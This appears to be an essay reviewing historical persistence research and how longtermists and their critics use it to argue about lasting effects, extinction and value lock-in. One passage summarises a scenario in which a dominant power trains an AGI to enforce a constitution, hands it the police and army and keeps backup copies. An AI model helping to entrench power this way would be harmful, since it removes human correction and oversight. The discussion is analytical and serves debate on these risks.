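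Voth's reply predates the 2025 method, which is open to objections of its own. One is that location controls may remove real historical effects along with spurious trends. Europeans died mostly in the tropics, so if their deaths shaped institutions, the effect would also follow a broad geographical pattern. The location variables account for 46% of the variation in settler mortality, and the test discards that part. In a study of distance from Jesuit missions in South America, they account for 76%, which leaves little variation to test. A high p value therefore does not necessarily refute the original finding. But the discarded variation cannot support the finding either, because climate, crops and distance from markets follow the same broad patterns, and their influence cannot be separated from that of history.

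A second objection is that the test has low power, so it will often miss a real effect. A threshold of 3.2 is demanding, and Kelly had found that this type of t statistic usually rises by 20% to 50% when a researcher assumes eight clusters instead of four. Low power cannot explain the results for the six studies in which Conley and Kelly accept ordinary standard errors, because the usual threshold of about 2 applies there and none of the six is significant at 5%. It may well matter for the other 24.

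The full list of p values suggests that it does. If none of the 30 treatments had any effect and nobody had selected them for their results, about half the p values would be above 0.5. Only five are above 0.5 when large clusters are used. Real effects measured too imprecisely to reach significance would produce this pattern, but so would selection. Economists can pair hundreds of historical variables with hundreds of modern outcomes, and journals mostly publish the pairs that correlate. Voth gave the example of witch-hunting, which could plausibly have lowered the status of women to this day. He knew of no paper reporting such an effect and suspected that the link could not be shown.

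Whether a study's result holds up also depends on the method. Conley and Kelly tried estimating the effect separately within each large geographic cluster and then comparing the estimates. Under this approach, the Inquisition result is no longer significant, while a study of the tsetse fly and African population density, which had failed the earlier test with a p value of 0.21, becomes significant. In 18 of 27 studies, at least one cluster shows an effect opposite to the overall one. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, because each cluster contains few places. Conley and Kelly say that history's legacies may be overwhelming or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

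### Effects that fade, reverse or reappear

It is hard to tell from a significant coefficient at one date whether an effect is growing, shrinking or stable. Voth compares countries' incomes across five centuries and finds that income in 1500 explains 20% of the variation in 1998. Income at the most predictive of the earlier dates he considers explains 64%. He considers this fading surprisingly slow, because standard growth models predict that most of the gap between poor and rich countries will close within a few decades. However, these are plain correlations, and any advantage a country had throughout, such as a good coastline, would produce them even if early wealth had no lasting effect.

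There are also well-known reversals. The Caribbean sugar islands were once among the richest places in the world, and Italy, now rich, was poor two generations ago. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson argued in 2002 that among colonised territories, those that were richest in 1500 are now generally the poorest, because colonisers set up extractive institutions there. Conley and Kelly tested this finding too and got a p value of 0.80 with their full method, so the statistical evidence for systematic reversal is no more reliable than the evidence for persistence.

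Fading also affects the estimate in *Colonial Origins*, which is settler mortality's effect on income divided by its effect on institutions today. If early institutions partly faded, the effect on today's institutions will be small even if the early ones did great economic damage in the meantime, and the estimate will be too large. Casey and Klemp (2018), whose work Voth discusses, calculate that allowing for this lowers the estimate by 45%, which would take it from 0.94 to about 0.52.

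Researchers can directly observe how attitudes pass from parents to children. Dohmen and colleagues (2012) found that German parents' survey answers help predict their adult children's trust and willingness to take risks, but explain only 7% to 11% of the variation, a correlation of about 0.3. If attitudes passed only from parent to child, and in the same way each generation, the correlation would fall to about 0.01 after four generations. But schools, neighbours and laws also pass on attitudes, and differences between groups can outlast resemblance within families. Studies of migrants also suggest that attitudes persist. Nunn and Wantchekon found that people who had moved away from areas hit hard by the slave trades were still less trusting, which makes present local conditions a less likely explanation. *Persistence a critical review* (2023) finds moderate evidence for long-term effects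 passed on through parentage.

Germany is a rare case in which the speed of change is visible. In *Good-bye Lenin or Not?*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found that people who had grown up under communism were more likely than West Germans to favour redistribution. Young people in the east are converging on western attitudes, which should take one or two generations. But part of the gap may be older than communism, because the future East Germany already had lower church attendance before 1945 and stronger support for the Communists in the interwar years.

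Some effects appear only after a long delay. Ottoman armies devastated parts of Austria in 1529 and 1683, yet for most of the twentieth century the towns that had suffered were no more right-wing than others. Ochsner and Roesel (2017) found that this changed after 2005, when the far-right Freedom Party began campaigning against Turkish membership of the European Union. A regression on recent elections alone would make the hostility look continuous over three centuries, but the political effect depended on a party using the memory. Similarly, the income gap in Nunn's study widened only after African independence.

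The location of towns is the closest case to lock-in. Michaels and Rauch (2018) compared Britain, where urban life collapsed after the Roman legions left, with France, where it continued. The collapse was a large enough shock to end the Roman pattern in Britain, and when towns grew again in the medieval period, they were much more likely to be at sites with good access to the coast or to rivers. French towns mostly stayed where the Romans had put them, at a lasting economic cost, because no single generation had enough reason to pay for a move.

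Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, propose as a general rule that culture lasts longer where the climate stays similar from one generation to the next, because customs that served grandparents are then more likely to serve their grandchildren. They found that people whose ancestors lived with less stable climates attach less importance to tradition today. This is itself a persistence study, with 72 observations. The p value for this finding is 0.011 in the original regression, 0.28 with Conley and Kelly's simple location controls and 0.07 with their full method.

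## How longtermists and their critics have used the findings

The philosopher William MacAskill was writing *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a popular defence of longtermism, while economists were arguing over Kelly's critiques. A draft discussed Nunn's work on the slave trades, including his paper with Wantchekon. Because of the critiques, MacAskill commissioned the researcher Jaime Sevilla to check some of the best-known persistence studies. Sevilla finished *Persistence: A Critical Review* in 2021.

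### Sevilla's review and MacAskill's book

Sevilla replicated and extended seven studies. Two examined the slave trades' effects on income and on trust. The others linked the early spread of the Catholic Church to individualism, self-government in medieval Italian cities to civic behaviour, medieval trade in South Asia to religious tolerance, medieval pogroms in Germany to later antisemitism, and ploughing to attitudes about gender.

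He at first strongly suspected that such findings were mistakes, but he partly changed his mind. The last four studies on that list still looked unreliable to him. For instance, the natural experiment in the South Asian study gave no significant result, and the German results lost significance once he adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. He found Nunn's income study suggestive but too small, and its causal estimate lost significance when he controlled for precolonial prosperity. The studies of the Church and of mistrust impressed him more.

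Sevilla also averaged the effect sizes, a calculation he called naive. Places that differed by one standard deviation in the historical event differed by about 0.28 standard deviations in the modern outcome. In the analyses that used a natural experiment to isolate cause and effect, the figure was about 0.11. He took this to mean that at most a tenth of a deliberate cultural change would survive. But the event and the outcome are usually different things, so the figure doesn't measure how much of a change survives. For example, a coefficient linking slave exports to trust measures how much modern trust varies with past exports, not how much of an original loss of trust remains.

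Sevilla concluded that the seven papers together provide "moderate evidence" of long-term effects passed on through parentage. The evidence for parentage comes from studies of immigrants' children, who live in the same country but have ancestors from different places. The courts and schools they share cannot explain why their attitudes match their ancestors' history. These studies are still open to spatial autocorrelation, because the ancestral homelands are near one another, and Sevilla acknowledged that it could have produced spurious correlations in the papers he reviewed. He rated the study of mistrust above Nunn's income study, but it later did much worse in Conley and Kelly's tests, so "moderate" now looks somewhat generous.

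MacAskill left the persistence studies out of *What We Owe The Future* because, as he explains in its *End Notes*, he "did not feel confident enough" in the findings. The notes refer readers to Voth for a defence, and Sevilla's review is among the book's *Supplementary Materials*. Since the book does not depend on persistence studies, refuting them would not refute its argument.

MacAskill relies on case histories and surveys as evidence that values persist. One case is Confucianism, which became dominant at the Chinese court about 2,000 years ago after competing with several other schools. He notes that countries with a Confucian heritage still form a distinct cluster in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. In the notes to What We Owe The Future, he calls this "suggestive but not conclusive", because the cluster reflects only a few of the survey's questions and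 national averages sometimes jump from one round to the next. A further problem with the case histories is that people remember Confucianism because it lasted. To estimate how often a philosophy survives for two millennia, researchers would need a sample that included dozens of forgotten schools.

MacAskill thinks that if civilisation does not end first, there is a more than 80% chance that values will eventually be locked in, and a more than 10% chance that this will happen this century. He adds that these numbers carry "extraordinary amounts of uncertainty". The estimates depend mostly on his expectations about artificial intelligence.

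### Thorstad's case for persistence scepticism

David Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, uses the same literature against longtermism. He accepts that the best option available is sometimes one whose expected long-term benefits exceed the short-term effects of every alternative, but argues that this happens much less often than longtermists suppose.

Part of Thorstad's argument concerns what he calls rapid diminution. Very large effects on the future are possible, but they add little to an action's expected value if their probability falls faster than their size grows. Suppose an action's long-term effect follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives saved. The chance that it saves more than fifty lives is then below one in a million. A bell curve makes extreme outcomes very rare by construction, and Thorstad does not claim that it always applies. To show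 that large lasting effects are rare in practice, he turns to persistence studies.

Thorstad's main evidence is wartime bombing, which Davis and Weinstein (2008) studied in Japan and Miguel and Roland (2011) studied in Vietnam. About half a century later, the most heavily bombed areas did not differ significantly from the least affected ones in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Thorstad acknowledges the positive findings about ploughs, the slave trades and the Catholic Church, but discounts them because they are few, other researchers dispute them, and most of the events also had short-term effects of comparable importance.

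The bombing studies are good evidence that places can recover from the loss of buildings and people, but much weaker evidence about institutions or values, which bombs do not directly destroy. Hiroshima's recovery may even be an example of persistence, since what drew people there before the war, such as its harbour, was still there afterwards. Both studies compare areas within one country, so they cannot detect a change that affected the whole of Japan or Vietnam. Thorstad himself notes that the atomic bombings ended a major war, and says he means only their local economic and demographic effects.

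His description of the literature is harder to defend. He says the findings of persistence studies are "largely negative" and cites Albouy and Voth among others. But Albouy disputed the data in one study, and Voth defends the field. Nearly all the well-known papers report positive findings, though many of these did badly when Kelly retested them. The number of published effects also doesn't show how common such effects are, because selective publication inflates the number and gaps in the historical record reduce it.

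Thorstad cites Kelly's 2019 paper and Sevilla's review as grounds for doubting the positive findings. Nunn's income study did well in Kelly's paper, so the paper is a poor source for doubts about that study. Its 2025 successor is a better source. Persistence scepticism also claims that most actions have no large lasting effect, which imprecise estimates cannot establish. Such estimates do help Thorstad if, as he argues, longtermists carry the burden of proof.

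None of this undermines his point about short-term effects, which does not depend on any t statistic. The slave trades killed or enslaved millions of people, so anyone deciding in 1700 whether to oppose them had an overwhelming reason to do so without considering incomes in 2000. Even if every persistence study were correct, few would describe a decision that concern for the distant future should have changed.

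### Why extinction is a separate case

Extinction is permanent even without parents, laws or roads to transmit its effects. Thorstad accepts this and discusses the Space Guard Survey, a set of asteroid-tracking projects funded by the United States Congress. Since the 1990s, the survey has mapped about 95% of near-Earth asteroids more than 1 km across, at a cost of $70 million. He grants for the sake of argument that its expected long-term benefits exceeded the short-term benefits of anything else Congress could have funded.

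He assumes that such an asteroid hits Earth once in 6,000 centuries, that an undetected impact has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and that at least 10 trillion people will live in the future. He arrives at about $7 per expected life saved, but this figure leaves out the rarity of impacts. Accounting for that rarity raises the cost to about $42,000. Today the most effective charities can save a life for several thousand dollars, so the survey saves more expected lives per dollar only if the future population is larger than his lowest estimate. A report among the What We Owe The Future materials gives a conservative figure of 100 trillion future lives, which would lower the cost to about $4,200. Its less cautious estimate of 10³⁰ lives would make the cost negligible.

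Some longtermists reply that this concession undermines Thorstad's conclusion, at least for charity. If a dollar given to asteroid monitoring does more good in the long run than the best alternative does in the short run, then anyone deciding where to give a dollar has a longtermist option. The persistence literature doesn't affect that argument. But the argument requires that asteroid monitoring still needs the money, which critics doubt now that the survey has found most of the large asteroids. It also gives little support to the causes longtermists favour. Most of them prioritise risks from AI, for which there is no record of past events comparable to the record of asteroid impacts.

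MacAskill has since questioned how special extinction is. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he argues that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that remain. Even if all life on Earth ended, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect who lives here, and might be worth about 75% less than it first seems. If he is right, even the case for preventing extinction depends partly on judging that human civilisation would be no worse than its replacements.

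### Arguments for lock-in from future technology

The main arguments for lock-in start from what future technology could do. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the mental work people can, would make it possible to preserve detailed goals almost perfectly and to build institutions that would probably pursue those goals for at least millions of years.

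In the Forethought essay, MacAskill summarises how lock-in might work. A dominant power would write a constitution and train an AGI to enforce it. The power would then give the AGI control of the police and army, or build military and police machines that obey the constitution. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident could destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, a stored copy could be reloaded to check whether they still follow their original goals. MacAskill compares this to settling disputes over the United States Constitution by raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. Older constitutions drift because the people who wrote them die and others interpret the text.

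MacAskill's own argument is broader. He grants that civilisation has been in constant flux, but compares it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but eventually stops with the ball in one slot. Past rulers died, could not choose their successors' values, and faced rebellion, invasion and new inventions. He argues that technology could remove each of these causes of change, for instance through very long lifespans or the ability to design the preferences of new minds. A government could also entrench itself gradually, using 10 years of secure power to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

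The process is less automatic than its name suggests. If each step had a 90% chance of success, the regime would have only a 35% chance of completing the ten steps that would take it past 10,000 years. Lock-in for millions of years requires the chance of failure to keep shrinking from one step to the next.

Weak evidence of persistence does little to undermine either argument, since both predict that older effects would fade without the new technology. But if the future will differ so much from the past, history cannot provide much support for them either. Much of the history in the Forethought essay shows only that rulers often try to entrench their beliefs. Mary I of England burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I was executing Catholics. The Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229 did lead to the disappearance of Catharism, a Christian sect, by 1350. This shows that force can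 eliminate a belief, but not that it can keep the victor's own beliefs in place.

MacAskill makes one claim that does depend on persistence. He suggests that the American founders may turn out to have shaped the very long-term future, because their Constitution has preserved liberal values in recognisable form for more than two centuries and AGI-based institutions might one day adopt those values. Evidence on how long laws and constitutions last is directly relevant to this claim.

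### Close votes and lasting policies

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff has measured how long policies last. The study's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), describes more than 800 US state policies put to close referendums since 1900. Freitas-Groff compared policies that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed, a regression discontinuity like Dell's. Chance largely determines which side wins a vote decided by a point or two, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

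Passing a referendum raised the probability that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. The gap shrank mostly in the first years and decades after the vote, as voters or legislators adopted some of the failed policies, and much more slowly after that.

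This is stronger evidence than most persistence studies provide, because neighbouring places with similar histories are much less likely to create a false result. It also directly measures whether the policy itself survived. However, the 100-year figure can come only from votes held in the first decades of the period, and a law that has not been repealed may no longer have much effect.

Freitas-Groff finds that policies last mainly because people stop paying attention to them after the vote. Policies that attracted more news coverage or directly affected more people persisted less. MacAskill describes lock-in as the opposite process, in which powerful people guard the things they care about most. The study therefore gives some reason to hope that an obscure reform will last a century, but it provides little support for the idea that a society's most contested values would last that long.

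### How fast effects fade

Longtermists need effects that last much longer than any of these studies can observe. The table uses invented rates to illustrate an effect that keeps a fixed share of its size each century. The last column adds up the effect over all future centuries, counting the first at full size.

| Share kept each century | Left after 2 centuries | Left after 100 centuries | Total, in centuries at full size |
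|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | about 2 in 10 billion | 5 |
| 99% | 98% | 37% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 90% | 1,000 |

Two centuries of data could in principle distinguish the first row (80%) from the second (99%), since 64% of the effect would remain at the first rate and 98% at the second. But even a researcher who knew the effect's original size exactly would need a t statistic of nearly 6 to rule out the 80% rate when the true rate was 99%. Nunn's main regression has a t statistic of about 3 before any correction for spatial autocorrelation. Researchers also rarely know the original size, because nobody measured trust or household consumption in 1700. Distinguishing 99% from 99.9% would require a t statistic above 100, although the totals for those two rates differ tenfold.

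A constant rate is a strong assumption. The gap between passed and failed referendums shrank quickly and then slowly, so projecting the early decline forward would have understated how long the gap lasted. The income gap in Nunn's study widened after the 1960s. Neither gap changed at a single rate that could be extended over 100 centuries.

The arithmetic also applies to extinction. If humanity faced a one-in-six risk of extinction every century, averting extinction this century would secure only about six more centuries on average. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates total existential risk this century at one in six, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. The expected future is vast only if the risk falls a long way and stays low.

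Longtermists can accept that most effects fade and still care about the exceptions. If an action has a 90% chance of an effect that keeps 80% of its size each century, and a 10% chance of one that starts at the same size but keeps 99%, the expected total is 14.5 times the effect in the first century. The unlikely, longer-lasting effect contributes 10 of that 14.5. But longtermists still need a reason to think the lasting effect would be good. Thorstad argues that people usually lack such a reason, so possible benefits and harms largely cancel out. His example is the Roman sack of Carthage. It changed the course of Western history, but it is still hard to tell whether for better or worse.
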